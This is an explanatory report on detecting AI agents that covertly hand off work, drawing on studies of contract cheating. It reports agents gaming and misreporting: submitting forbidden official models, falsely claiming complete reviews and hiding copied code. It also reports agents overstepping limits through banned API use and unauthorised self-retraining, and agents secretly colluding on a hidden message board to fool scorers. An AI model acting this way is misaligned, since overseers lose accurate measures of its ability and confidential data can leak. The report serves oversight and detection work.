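# Detecting AI agents that covertly hand off assigned work to other models or people

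## What a covert hand-off is and where it has been seen

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. People now give agents jobs that run for hours, such as repairing a program or running an experiment. The person, organisation or monitoring system that checks the results is the agent's overseer. An overseer sees the finished product, often with a trajectory, which is the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Either way, the overseer tends to assume that the agent did the work itself.

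An agent with internet access can pass its task to another model, get help from other agents, hire a person or download existing work, and then present the result as its own. This is a covert hand-off when someone or something else did a substantive part of the work, the overseer had not permitted it, and the agent did not disclose it. The model, agent or person that did the work is a hidden subcontractor.

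The problem changes if any one of these conditions is missing. Many agent systems let a main agent start helper agents, known as subagents, and split a job among them. If the overseer has allowed this and the subagents' work appears in the record, the delegation is not covert. An agent that breaks a rule against helpers and reports having done so has misbehaved, but the overseer can learn of it from the report. Detection becomes a problem when the agent had no permission and did not report the hand-off, so the overseer must find out some other way.

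"Substantive" is the hardest term to define. An agent that runs a compiler, queries a search engine or calls a calculator is using tools rather than handing off the assignment. A workable criterion is whether the overseer would judge the agent or its output differently if they knew who did the work. This depends on the job. If the job is a test of writing ability, a draft from another model defeats the purpose. If the job is to ship working software, the overseer may not care which model wrote a minor function, though they may care a great deal about where the source code was sent. The distinction is also less clear when the tools themselves contain models, as when a search tool returns a summary that another model wrote.

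An agent that pastes a paragraph from an article without credit has plagiarised, which is a different offence from a covert hand-off. A reviewer can find the plagiarism by comparing the text with the published original, but work made to order has no published original. Ready-made products fall between the two. A downloaded program or model does have an original, but this report counts submitting the whole thing in place of the assigned work as a hand-off, because the agent has still let someone else do its job.

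Calling another model is probably the easiest form of covert hand-off for an agent, since it can take only a few lines of code. Enlisting other agents requires a channel between them, which the overseer may have provided for another purpose. Paying a person requires money and an account, so it leaves more traces outside the agent's machine. Submitting a ready-made product requires only a download. The company that serves the model may also swap in a different one, perhaps a cheaper one, without telling the customer. The agent does nothing wrong in this case, known as model substitution by the provider, so reading its trajectory for signs of misconduct will not reveal the swap.

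The harm to the overseer depends on the form of the hand-off. The most direct harm is a false measure of the agent's ability. The subcontractor's test score is recorded as the agent's, and people then use it to decide what to trust the agent with. An agent that gives a task to an outsider usually shares the task's materials too, which may include private code or customer records. If the work is faulty, the overseer will investigate an agent that did not produce the fault, and may never learn who did. The overseer's safety testing of the agent also gives no assurance about the subcontractor. Provider-side substitution causes the first and last of these problems, even though nobody has given the agent's task to an outsider in the ordinary sense.

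### Contract cheating

Universities have faced a version of this problem for much longer. TEQSA's *Addressing contract cheating to safeguard academic integrity* (2026), a guide from Australia's higher education regulator, describes contract cheating as students outsourcing their assessments to a third party. The third party may be a commercial provider, another student, a relative or an acquaintance, and may or may not be paid. The best-known commercial provider is the essay mill, a business that writes assignments for students to submit as their own. The guide also lists online labour markets, banks of pre-written essays, file-sharing sites and paid exam takers, so students already have access to most of the forms of hand-off open to an agent, including ready-made work.

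Estimates of how common this is among students depend heavily on what researchers count and how they ask. TEQSA reports that two analyses of pooled earlier surveys both found that about 3.5% of students admit to paying for work. Later surveys of more than 10,000 students each also counted file-sharing sites and unpaid help from friends and family, and found rates of 7% to 12%. An Australian study of 4,098 students tried to encourage honest answers. The researchers donated to a charity of each student's choice and told half of the students that the charity would get more if their answers were more truthful, according to the University of Western Australia's *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*. Only around 2% of the students admitted to buying and submitting a bespoke assignment, but the researchers estimated that 8% to 11% most likely engage in commercial contract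 cheating.

Contract cheating is the closest well-studied human parallel because assessors face a very similar problem. The submitted work may be original and competent, and match nothing in any database. The offence is that someone other than the student wrote it, and the work itself may show no obvious sign of that. Educators and researchers therefore treat contract cheating as a different kind of offence from plagiarism, one that is harder to detect and that education alone will not stop.

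Handed-off work can also pass through more people than the person who started it knows. *How to identify and prevent contract cheating* (Wolfe, 2019) describes a case at Indiana University of Pennsylvania in which a student paid someone $500 to take an online course. That person passed the course on to a woman in Canada but did not pay her, so she called the university and offered proof. Overseers of AI agents should not count on this kind of evidence, because a model that receives a request through a paid service has no reason to report it.

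The parallel is weak on motive. Students who buy essays plan the purchase, and TEQSA cites several studies in which students gave fear of detection and punishment as their main reason for not cheating. It is far from clear that anything similar restrains an agent. The best-documented agent cases look more like workarounds tried after repeated failure than like planned fraud.

### PostTrainBench

The clearest of those cases come from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to measure whether agents can do a piece of AI research on their own. The task is post-training, the phase that turns a raw language model (a base model) into a useful assistant. In each run, an agent received one of four small base models, one of seven target tests covering areas such as mathematics, coding and creative writing, and ten hours on a single high-end processor with internet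 access. It had to train the base model to do as well as possible on the target test and submit the result. Every agent faced all 28 pairings of model and test.

The agents were largely free to choose their data and methods, but they could not train on the test questions, tamper with the scoring software, or use any model other than the one provided. The last rule matters most here because the developers of the four base models had already released free, fully post-trained official versions. On the benchmark's weighted average, the untouched base models scored 7.5%, the best agent's models 23.2%, and the official versions 51.1%. An agent that secretly submitted the official version could therefore expect to more than double the best agent's score.

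In early runs with simpler prompts, Claude, Anthropic's model, downloaded an official post-trained model instead of training the base one. In response, Rank and colleagues rewrote the prompts and added a judge, a second language model that audited each run's code, training scripts and data for forbidden models and test questions. If the judge found cheating, the run received the base model's score. In at least one later run, Claude noticed that the official version of one model was good at the target task, went back to the user's instructions, and concluded that it had to use the base model.

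Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, tried repeatedly to train the smallest Qwen base model, but each attempt produced unusable results. It then submitted the official, off-the-shelf version of that model as its final answer. This clearly meets two of the three conditions for a covert hand-off. Other people, the engineers who post-trained the official model, had done all of the work that mattered, and the rules forbade the swap.

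The case falls short on the third condition. In the docstring of its script, the descriptive comment at the top of a program, the agent wrote that all its attempts at fine-tuning had failed and that "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission". ("Instruct" is the usual label for an official post-trained version.) Anyone who opened the file could read this. The hand-off was unauthorised but poorly hidden, and it would have misled only an overseer who looked only at the score.

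The penalty could have done little to deter Kimi K2.5, whatever the agent knew about it. A flagged run gets the base model's score, and a run whose training had yielded only garbage was not going to beat that score by much anyway.

In the second case, an agent got outside help with part of its job. The scoring software for some of the tests had to call one of OpenAI's models, so the agents had a key for OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which programs use the company's models. An instruction in the scoring script explicitly forbade any other use of the key. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, was training a base model for creative writing. About two and a half hours in, it noted in its reasoning that generating training data through the API was not allowed, and it switched to open datasets. Several training attempts then failed. Around the seventh hour, it considered using the API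 to produce 200 to 500 synthetic prompts and responses, then ran a script that called GPT-4o mini to do so, without mentioning the rule again.

Rank and colleagues think the agent did this after acknowledging the ban because the instruction had probably dropped out of its context, the limited stretch of text a model can consult at once. That is plausible for a session of this length, though a single trace cannot rule out that the agent would have broken the rule with the text still in view. If the explanation is right, the agent handed off the work without intending to deceive, and repeating the rule at intervals might have prevented it. The overseer would still have received a product with an unauthorised contributor.

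The case also shows that disclosure depends on what the overseer reads. The call to GPT-4o mini is plainly visible in the trajectory, but someone who received only the trained model would have found it much harder to discover.

One can infer little from these results about how often covert hand-offs occur. In the extended round of testing, Rank and colleagues found one case of a forbidden model and 23 flags for contamination, which means training on the test's own questions or close copies of them. Contamination is cheating, but it is not a hand-off. One contamination case is still relevant because the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, appears to have tried to hide its copying by adding a suffix to the names of copied functions while leaving their logic and test cases unchanged. The one model substitution was made openly. The judge found no disguised substitution, though Rank and colleagues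 acknowledge that it may err in both directions. An audit of scripts works best when agents write down what they did, as Kimi K2.5 did. A silent swap with a plausible training script left beside it would have been much harder for the judge to catch.

### Secret teamwork in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. The episode became famous because some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is relevant to covert hand-offs because the agents divided up their work.

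Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the episode for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some agents with identical tasks teamed up, sometimes to cheat and sometimes to look for the intended solution, which each was meant to find alone.

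One agent became a coordinator after reasoning that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments further down. When the investigators sampled 30 trajectories at random, they found that 9 of the agents had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half. The investigators also relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to get through the enormous volume of material. Even at the low end of that range, agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart had a working system for subcontracting to each other.

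This behavior had features of covert hand-off, but it was closer to candidates colluding in an exam than to a student buying an essay. The agents had no permission to cooperate, and others did substantive work for them. They used a channel that their overseer had not set up for the purpose, and some falsified parts of their own transcripts. Most of the joint effort, however, went into fooling the automated scorer, often because the assigned task was impossible, and comparatively little went into completing one another's assignments.

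In this incident, agents got help more easily than the student literature would lead one to expect. A student has to pay someone or find a willing friend, but these agents took on work for others at some risk to their own tasks. They joined the board's largest project even though they recognised that it was outside their assignments. Wijk and colleagues point to a belief that the group's research would be useful and to a general inclination to help "peers". An overseer who runs many agents side by side may therefore also be supplying the agents that take on handed-off work.

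### Neighbouring cases and reports from users

An agent can also cause the wrong model to do the work by changing the model itself. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular described a controlled experiment in which this happened, in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. One copy of a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) ran a coding agent. Another copy ran an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language, a task on which it initially scored 0%. The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, retrained it, and installed the new version, which then ran both the application and every future instance of the agent.

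The agent did the repair itself, using tools and access that Irregular had given it, so there was no concealed subcontractor. The case is still related to covert hand-offs because, after the repair, a model that no one had separately approved was doing the work under the old model's name. In related experiments, Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could reproduce sensitive information from its training and could lose a refusal that earlier training had taught it. Covert hand-offs carry similar risks of leaked data and unvetted work. Agents proposed retraining more often when they had training tools and weights available, and less often when the application offered an obvious fix. Even capable models did not complete the whole update reliably.

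Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. The education company SmarterX relays a post by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who wrote that an AI assistant went into his Google Drive unasked, found a document of app ideas, and had a separate coding agent build them into his app without telling him. If the account is accurate, the assistant used a second agent without permission or disclosure. However, the only source is one person's social media post, and Lemkin had never assigned the work to anyone, so this is more a case of an agent exceeding its job than of an agent handing off assigned work.

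Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) made the one attempt to collect such complaints systematically, in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used a language model to sort 163,487 posts about agents from eight Reddit communities, and built a taxonomy called MANDATE with 23 categories of failure. One category, "unsanctioned delegation", covers agents that exceed what the user authorised when delegating to subagents, for example by starting unnecessary ones or giving them excessive permissions. It accounted for 42 of the 6,623 failures they identified, or 0.6%.

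The 42 reports show that people run into unauthorised delegation, but they do not measure how often covert hand-offs happen. The category includes subagents that the user could see and merely thought wasteful, and it does not cover hired people or ready-made products. More importantly, users can only complain about what they notice. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who placed unsanctioned delegation among the failures that are both severe and hard to spot. The ranking of failures on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how often the surveyed users had experienced them.

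There are very few confirmed cases of fully concealed subcontracting, in which an agent has an outside model or person do its assigned task, hides the fact, and passes off the result as its own. On a strict reading, none of the cases above qualifies. Kimi K2.5 left a note, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max made its forbidden calls in the open record. The agents in the July incident hid some of what they did, but mostly to beat a scorer.

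Known cases may be few because the behaviour is rare, or because audits catch only the careless ones. The PostTrainBench audit gives modest support to the first explanation, since agents there had a strong incentive to substitute a model and the judge caught only one doing it. The student figures suggest taking the second seriously, since the Australian study's estimate of commercial contract cheating was several times the share of students who admitted buying an assignment. Those researchers could offer students a reason to be honest. It is not obvious what would give an agent a similar reason, so an overseer has to rely on clear rules and on evidence from the work itself.

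## Setting the delegation rule and requiring disclosure

An overseer learns little from finding a helper agent in a work record unless they told the agent beforehand whether it could use one. Agents differ widely in how often they delegate when no rule is set. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long file-review jobs without requiring or forbidding subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 started subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Four models with downloadable weights each did so in 45 to 74 runs, and Grok-4.6 in five. Claude Opus 5, three GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

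These differences may come from the software as much as from the models. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report about the version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that they used. According to the report, that version instructed only Opus 5 not to call subagents unless the user asked. If so, Anthropic had already set a delegation rule for that model, and most users would not have known. An overseer is better off writing their own delegation rule.

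### Choosing a rule

The strictest option is to forbid delegation. This makes a breach easy to define and suits tests of ability and jobs with confidential material, but it can make the work worse. In a controlled experiment, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half. Agents working alone opened 86.9% of the files on average, compared with 97.3% with subagents, and reported 49.9% of the planted defects, compared with 69.6%. Differences this large would be serious in a security audit, though a ban doesn't affect the work of an agent that would not have delegated anyway.

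Helpers are useful partly because they save space in the main agent's context. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent whose helpers each start with a fresh context, do the lengthy searching and return a short report. The model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 43.4 for the model it was built from. Some of that gain came from extra training. The main agent sees only each helper's final report, so the helpers must cite their sources.

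A second option is to permit only named helpers. The overseer lists which models or agents may help, which parts of the work they may do and what data they may receive. Lan and colleagues' system would fit this rule easily, since its helpers are copies of the main model and cannot start helpers of their own. The overseer can test every listed helper in advance, but has to update the list whenever a helper's version changes.

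The loosest rule lets the agent delegate freely as long as it discloses doing so. This suits open-ended work in which the overseer cares mainly about the product and cannot foresee what help the agent will need. The agent breaks this rule by failing to disclose, so the rule depends on accurate reports from the agent or the overseer's ability to check them. For most work, the best default seems to be a list of named helpers that the agent may use.

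### Obedience and honesty in the overclaiming study

The controlled experiment tested six models on five jobs under two instructions, with 20 runs of each combination, or 1,200 runs in total. One instruction told the agent to use subagents for substantive portions of the work. The other told it not to do this and to carry out and synthesise everything itself. All 600 runs under the first instruction started at least one subagent, and none of the 600 under the second did.

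Four of the six models never delegated even without the ban, so their results don't show whether it works. The other two, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, delegated in 105 of 200 runs without the ban and in none of 200 with it. Even for them, the temptation to break the ban was mild. The jobs were feasible, and the researchers had restricted internet access to a few approved services, so the agents had little chance to enlist an outside model or download a finished product. The agents that broke PostTrainBench's restrictions did so after repeated failures. A clear rule probably stops casual delegation, but this experiment doesn't show what an agent will do when it is stuck.

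The same study gives much less reason to trust agents' reports. The five jobs were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release decision, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a planning exercise with 519 documents. All the material for each job fitted within every proprietary model's context, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. The researchers used each transcript to work out what the agent had opened. They counted files generously, including any file with at least one unique line in a tool result, whether the main agent or a subagent had opened it. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with this record.

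Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs where they could choose whether to delegate. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in either way ranged from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

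Requiring subagents reduced misleading reports from 276 to 183 of the 600 runs, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, possibly because a main agent may not know what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

These figures don't measure how often agents would hide a subcontractor. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they measured what agents reported about their reading, not about their use of helpers. Still, the agents misdescribed their work even though the prompt had asked about its scope and nobody had given them a reason to lie. An overseer should therefore check the claims in a disclosure form, even if agents might admit the truth when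 asked directly.

### A model rule and disclosure form

A short rule for the named-helpers option could read:

> Do the assigned work yourself. You may use the helpers on the attached list for the parts shown there, but they may not pass the work on. Do not let any other model, agent, person or ready-made product do a substantive part of the task, even if your own attempts fail. Ordinary tools, such as compilers and search engines, are allowed. If you need other help, stop and ask. If you cannot finish, submit what you have and explain what is missing. Complete the disclosure form even if you used no help.

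The rule mentions failed attempts because the known cases went wrong when the agent failed at its task. An agent also needs an acceptable way to fail, or its only options are to break the rule or submit nothing.

| Disclosure question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Which part of the work does this entry cover? | Tests for the payments module |
| Who or what did it? | One subagent, started by the main agent |
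| Which model and exact version? | The identifier returned by the provider |
| What data did it receive? | Two source files, no customer records |
| Who gave permission, and when? | Overseer, in the helper list, before work began |
| Who checked the result, and how? | The main agent ran the tests but did not read all the code |
| Where is the record? | Name of the subagent's session log |

A proposed technical standard, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), requires a similar entry for every step in a chain of delegation, recording who validated the step, who delegated to whom, when, and with what permissions. It is worth also requiring the agent to report whether it checked a helper's work, because it can pass that work on without examining it. The overseer should fill in what they can from logs and leave the agent to supply the rest. An agent that used no help should have to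 say so, because an overseer can act on a false "none" more easily than on an omission.

### Keeping the rule in force during long tasks

An agent given a rule at the start of a job may no longer have it in its context several hours later. When the context fills up, the software usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three anti-cheating rules through long programming tasks. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule does not come back unless someone restates it. The average number of rules missing per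 summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

A ban on outside help is the kind of instruction that tends to be lost in compaction, when an agent's earlier context is replaced with a summary. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a missing requirement from its own files, but the ban may appear only in the context that was summarized. Lost rules do not explain all misconduct, since cheating in the programming tasks began before the first compaction.

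The delegation rule can be lost when an agent's context is summarized. One remedy is to repeat the rule, preferably by having the software reinsert it after every summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent not to act until told to. The summary omits this instruction, and the agent deletes ten emails without approval. The paper's remedy is a separate program that extracts such constraints and stores them apart from the task summary.

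Permission may also need to be renewed. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, recommends treating each reset or compaction as a new session, with the task and its permissions reloaded before the agent can use another tool. Zava cites an OpenAI report of an agent that, after a reset, took up an unrelated malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, similarly argues that when the task itself changes, the surrounding system should decide whether the new action is permitted. For hand-offs, it would be sensible to require fresh permission, for example, when an agent first requests an unlisted helper and whenever it tries to send task data somewhere new.

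Overseers should not rely on the agent to notice these moments. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on when to act and when to check with the user. The models first judged proposed actions, then received a subset of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks, although it could always ask. The two settings differed in several respects, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

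Explicit rules worked much better. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three models that Pochampally tested scored between 97.3% and 100%, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were short and synthetic, and involved matters such as files and purchases rather than hiring help over a ten-hour job. Still, the results suggest writing "ask before using any unlisted helper" rather than "ask when appropriate". The form of the question also matters. The agent acted on a plain "yes" after 97.5% of simple permission questions, but after only 65% of questions that also offered an alternative.

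### Signed credentials for delegation

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose building the rule into the permissions that agents carry. If agent A gives work to B and B passes part of it to C, A usually cannot watch C directly, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it with its own results. B stays responsible for the whole job, including the part done by C. Each hand-off carries only the permissions needed for that part. At set points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and get fresh authority from the human.

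Tomašev and colleagues suggest "Delegation Capability Tokens" to enforce the limits, for instance by granting read-only access to a single project folder. They offer these as illustrations rather than a finished protocol. They also point out that B may not want to reveal its supplier to A, which gives B a commercial motive for the concealment that worries an overseer.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. The person or system that starts the chain signs a first block of data setting out the permissions, budget, expiry date and maximum number of onward delegations. An agent that delegates adds its own signed block, naming itself, the helper, the purpose and the permissions passed on. Verification fails if it tries to widen those permissions. The agent that does the work can add a completion block with a digital fingerprint of the result. The system rejected all 600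 attacks in Prakash's tests and added about two milliseconds of delay in a trial with several agents. Completion blocks are optional, so an overseer who wants disclosure should require them. *Mandato* (2026) describes a related scheme in which the signed mandate can prohibit onward delegation, and an action that needs human confirmation cannot become automatic further down the chain.

No such credential can reveal a helper that nobody registered. Suppose an agent with a valid token reads a private file, pastes it into another company's chatbot and copies back the answer. The chatbot never touches the protected system, so it needs no token. The agent then signs the result with its own key. Every signature is valid, and the chain shows one agent doing the whole job, because a signature identifies only the key that submitted the work. The chain would also miss a hired person or a downloaded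 product.

Restricting access to credentials can still limit the damage from covert delegation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the passwords and keys, so an agent cannot share them with an outside model or person. Registering helpers routinely also makes it harder for an agent or its operator to excuse an unregistered one as a misunderstanding.

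### Reference samples to collect before work begins

Finding an unregistered helper takes other evidence, much of which depends on having something to compare with. A lecturer who doubts an essay may be able to look at the student's exam scripts. An agent's overseer has to create the equivalent, and should do so before the job starts, because the provider may update or withdraw the model by the time anyone becomes suspicious. A useful collection would include:

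- finished work and full trajectories from the same model version, software and settings, on several similar tasks, with outside access and subagents switched off;
- some failed attempts, since a sudden jump in quality is easier to judge if the overseer knows how the agent's failures look;
- work by each permitted helper, and by models that the agent might plausibly use as substitutes;
- repeated answers to a private set of prompts, obtained directly from the model's developer, with the date, version and settings;
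- digital fingerprints of ready-made products that would satisfy the task, such as official versions of a model the agent is supposed to train;
- normal ranges for time, cost, network connections and number of subagents.

The overseer should use technical controls to enforce the isolation while collecting the first set, and check that the controls worked. In the July 2026 incident, agents that OpenAI believed to be working alone were exchanging messages. The agent also should not be able to read the samples, since it could imitate them or pass them to a subcontractor.

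## Tracing the output through work records

After an agent submits its work, the overseer can check whether the job's records account for the output. Universities increasingly investigate students the same way. According to TEQSA's *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), a guide for investigators, early cases relied mainly on what markers noticed in the essay, such as an unfamiliar style or a jump in quality. The regulator now treats these impressions as a reason to investigate, but as fairly weak evidence on their own. Stronger evidence comes from data on how, when and where the student produced the file, ideally collected across a whole degree.

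### Files, learning platforms and keystrokes

A Word document's metadata includes its author's name, creation date and total editing time. TEQSA's warning signs include a stranger's name, a very short editing time and wiped properties. Some large cheating services also leave job numbers or client codes in the metadata. All of this is easy to check, but a student may have an innocent explanation, such as having written the essay on a friend's computer or copied the final version into a new file. TEQSA expects such a student to be able to produce drafts.

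Word also records some of a document's editing history by giving each editing session that ends in a save a code, called a revision save identifier, and attaching it to the text added or changed. An essay written over several days has many codes scattered through its paragraphs, whereas text pasted in all at once tends to carry only one. Johnson and Davies (2020), in *Using Digital Forensic Techniques to Identify Contract Cheating*, examined an essay that a student had admitted buying. They coloured the text by code and saw large blocks of a single colour, broken up by minor corrections from one editing session. A 106-word extract from their own paper contained 12 codes. The pattern of codes was more informative than their number, but a student who moves genuine work into a new file can produce similar blocks, and the study covered only one purchased essay.

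Later experiments in *The Generation of Revision Identifier (rsid) Numbers in MS Word* (Spennemann and Singh, 2024) showed that Word does not number these codes in increasing order, although its published standard requires this, so an investigator cannot use them to reconstruct the exact sequence of edits. Word can also create a new code when someone merely emails a file from within the program or saves it in another format. But every new document inherits some codes from the template on the computer where it was created, which could help an investigator link essays from several students to one ghostwriter.

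Learning platforms also record what students did before submitting their work. TEQSA advises investigators to look for students who skipped the basic course materials but submitted advanced work, or who cited library sources they had apparently never opened. It also warns about false alarms, since honest students travel, share computers with housemates and study in unusual ways. Investigators should therefore combine several kinds of record before reaching a finding.

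Keystroke logs give the closest view of someone writing. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such logs can be used to distinguish composing an essay from copying one. The researchers paid online workers to write argumentative essays in 30 minutes, collected 4,992 of them before the release of ChatGPT, and selected 500 good ones. Other workers then retyped these word for word. A statistical model trained on 700 of the resulting 1,000 logs misclassified three of the remaining 300, an accuracy of 99%.

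People who were composing paused for an average of 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for the copyists. They also inserted about 308 characters into text they had already written and deleted 115 words, while the copyists inserted 11 characters and deleted 17 words. But this was an easy version of the detection problem, because the copyists had been told to type every word exactly and had no reason to hide what they were doing.

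Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, tested keystroke-based detectors on a harder task. Students first answered questions unaided and then used ChatGPT, with 34 students typing out its answers and 90 rewording them. A detector could err by missing a cheat or by accusing an honest writer. One detector's two error rates were 4% and 12% on copied answers, but 16% and 26% on reworded ones. A different design kept both rates near 17% on reworded answers but did worse on copied ones. When the researchers tested the detectors on data unlike their training data, one error rate reached 95%. Software that imitated human typing fooled two of the three detectors more than 90% of the time. Retraining fixed this, but only for the imitation software the researchers had used.

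### The equivalent records for an agent

Most of these records have a counterpart in an agent's work, although they do not always support the same conclusions.

| University record | Agent counterpart | What to look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document properties | File metadata and the program that created the file | A file that arrived complete from outside | An agent that controls the machine may be able to change it |
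| Revision history | Saved copies of the files after each step | A large block that appears in a single step | Agents often write whole files in one step |
| Learning-platform activity | Tool calls and results, such as files opened and tests run | Detailed work on material the agent never opened | The agent may know the subject from training |
| Keystroke log | The text the model generated, with token counts | A file longer than everything the agent wrote | A short command can produce a long file |

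Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The company that serves the model usually counts the tokens it reads and generates in each call, because it charges for them. These counts are roughly equivalent to the editing time recorded for a student's essay. An agent that submits a file several times longer than everything it generated should have to explain the difference, as should a student who submits a 3,000-word essay with four minutes of editing.

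The pauses and deletions in the keystroke studies have no equivalent in an agent's work records. A model produces tokens one after another whether it is composing or copying, and it may write a long file without revising a word. A lack of revision is therefore weak evidence that an agent handed off its work.

Copying is harder for an agent to hide than for a student. A student can copy from a second screen that no keystroke log captures, but anything a model copies from outside its training must first enter its context, and a complete trajectory contains that text. An overseer can therefore search the trajectory for the source instead of inferring from the agent's behaviour that one existed.

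### Tracing each passage

The overseer can carry out this search in six steps:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the output and the full record before the agent can change either. The record should include file histories, subagent logs and any text that compaction removed from the agent's context.
2. **Split the output into passages.** Use units that could have come from different places, such as a function in a program, a paragraph of a report or a table.
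3. **Find where each passage first appears.** For prose, software can compare overlapping sequences of eight words while ignoring spacing and capital letters.
4. **Label each passage.** It is *generated by the agent* if it first appears in text the model wrote, *returned by a tool* if it first appears in a tool result, and *unexplained* if it appears in neither.
5. **Inspect the tool-returned and unexplained passages.** For a tool result, read the call that produced it and find out what the agent sent, where it sent it and whether the delegation rule allowed this. For an unexplained passage, use the file history to find when the text appeared and which command was running.
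6. **Compare the labels with the token counts.** If the passages labelled as the agent's contain more tokens than the agent generated, either the labels are wrong or part of the record is missing.

The search has to find where a passage first appears because agents often reread their own files. When an agent writes a passage and later opens the file, the passage also appears in a tool result. Software that looked for any match could wrongly label the passage as outside work.

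The agent's requests can be as informative as the answers it receives. To hand off its assignment, an agent has to describe it to the subcontractor, so the outgoing message may closely resemble the overseer's instructions. TEQSA notes that students sometimes send a cheating service only minimal information, and the resulting essay misses required sources or content. An agent could make the same mistake, so if part of its output ignores requirements it follows elsewhere, an overseer has reason to check how that part was produced.

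In a hypothetical case that combines these measures, an overseer receives a 9,000-token report. According to the provider's records, the agent wrote only 1,200 tokens during the job, including its reasoning, messages and commands. The trajectory also contains an 8,800-token tool result that includes 94% of the report's eight-word sequences.

Even if every token the agent wrote had gone into the report, those tokens would make up only 13% of it. At least 7,800 tokens must have come from somewhere else, and the matching sequences suggest they came from the tool result.

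The overseer can also estimate how much the agent changed. At roughly three words for every four tokens, the report has about 6,750 words and almost as many overlapping eight-word sequences. About 400 of those sequences have no match. Changing one word breaks the eight sequences that contain it, so about 50 scattered word changes would explain the difference. So would a single rewritten passage of about 400 words, or 530 tokens. The overseer can tell which happened from where the mismatches are. In both cases, the agent received a nearly finished text and edited it lightly.

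To establish a covert hand-off, the overseer still has to find out where the tool result came from, because the percentages could be the same whether or not the agent handed off the work. The evidence would be strong if the agent had just sent the assignment to another company's model, but the agent would have done nothing wrong if it had opened last year's report, which the overseer had asked it to update.

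A low token count is stronger evidence of a handoff than a high count is of the agent doing its own work. If the same agent had generated 12,000 tokens, it might have composed the report, or it might have received the text from another model and written it out again token by token. The overseer would have to rely on the passage search to tell the difference.

### Innocent reasons for outside text

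Much of the text in software work is not written directly by any agent or person. An agent can use one short command to run a code generator that creates thousands of lines from a specification, or a program that sets up a new project from a template. Other tools produce lists of software components, licence texts and formatted data. These tools can make a file far longer than the agent's own output, just as copying an essay into a new document can leave it with only a few minutes of recorded editing time.

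An overseer can often test such an explanation by rerunning the generator. With the same version, settings and input, many generators produce the same file, apart from details such as dates. If the rerun produces a very different file, the overseer should look more closely at the original command. For a template, the overseer can compare the passage with the published original and then trace only the parts that differ.

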